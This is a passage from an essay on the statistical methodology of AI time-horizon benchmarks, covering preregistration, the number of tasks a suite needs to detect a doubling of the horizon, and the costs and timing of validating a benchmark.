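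Zhu, for example, followed such a plan. One hypothesis was that removing the effect of release date would reduce the general factor's share of the shared variation by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed. If each model had been counted once, instead of once per reasoning setting, the share would have fallen by 24.1 points and the hypothesis would have passed.

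The near miss is weak evidence about the models themselves, because the interval ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. But it shows how easily a small change in method can reverse a conclusion when the analyst is free to choose the method.

A plan shouldn't prevent corrections like the one METR (2026) made to its curve fitting in March. Publishing both the planned and the corrected results lets readers see how much difference the correction makes.

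### How many tasks are enough

To estimate how many tasks a suite needs to detect a doubling of the horizon, suppose two systems take the same tasks. The weaker one completes half of them, and the stronger one has twice its horizon. With a β of 0.8, the stronger system's odds of success are 2^0.8, or 1.74 to 1, so it completes 63.5% of the tasks. The suite therefore has to detect a gap of 13.5 percentage points.

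The number of tasks needed is

n = 7.85 × s²/d²

where d is the gap, 0.135, and s² is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on a task. The factor 7.85 corresponds to detecting a real gap 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The variance is

s² = 2(1 − r)(V + W/K)

As before, V measures how much a system's chance of success varies between tasks, W measures the variation between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs. GPT-5's results near its horizon suggest that V is 1/6 and W is 1/12, and METR makes six runs, so K is 6. The correlation between the two systems' scores on tasks of similar length is r.

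| Correlation between the systems | Tasks needed per difficulty band |
|---|---|
| 0 | 156 |
| 0.5 | 78 |
| 0.73 | 42 |

The last row uses the average correlation between METR's agents across tasks of all lengths. For tasks of similar length, a correlation of 0.5 is a more cautious assumption.

Each band can be fairly wide. If β is 0.8, a task half or twice as long as a system's horizon still provides 93% as much information as a task at the horizon, so a band could run from four to 16 hours. Seven such bands would cover tasks from one minute to a working month. With 78 tasks in each band, the suite would have 546, more than twice as many as TH1.1.

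Each band needs even more tasks if the tasks are related. If tasks come in groups of three, and the differences between the two systems have a correlation of 0.25 within a group, each band needs 117 tasks instead of 78.

A band with fewer tasks can detect only larger improvements. With a correlation of 0.5, 31 tasks can reliably detect a roughly threefold increase in the horizon, and 14 tasks can detect a roughly 6.5-fold increase.

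Fitting one curve to all the bands together would require fewer tasks, but it assumes that the curve has the same shape everywhere, which isn't true of METR's suite.

### When validation takes longer than a benchmark lasts

The main objection to all this is that AI improves so quickly that a suite might be too easy for the best systems by the time its builder finished every check. That can happen within weeks, as it nearly did with TH1.1, and METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to test a single system. The timings alone would also cost about $3.7 million for a band of 78 month-long tasks, at the earlier estimate of $48,000 to time people on each one.

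Not every result should be delayed until validation is complete, because late information about a dangerous ability could be worse than uncertain information. Kinniment and colleagues accepted a similar compromise when they used estimated human times in TH2.

Many of the checks are quick. Builders can test a scorer on known solutions before release and grade a sample of runs soon afterwards. Desai and colleagues have published their models' individual answers and scores, so a builder can run some of the same models on a new benchmark and compare the results. Zhu's tests need only a table of scores and release dates.

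Researchers can apply the results of slower studies to later suites of similar tasks. For example, they can reuse measurements of how accurately experts estimate task lengths, or of how often maintainers accept code that passes software tests. They would still have to repeat the studies on a small scale, because maintainers might accept passing code from newer systems more or less often.

Builders can also check tasks for the next suite while the current one is in use. The 73 tasks that METR added in TH1.1 weren't in its original paper and passed its quality checks later. Work on an old suite can still be worthwhile after models saturate it, because its results stay on the chart and affect the slope of the trend.

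Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every recommendation. They suggest that builders publish a completed checklist and explain each item they skipped. A suite with well-tested scoring but unverified human completion times could then support a claim that one system outperforms another on its tasks, while readers would know to treat a time horizon of "one week" as provisional.
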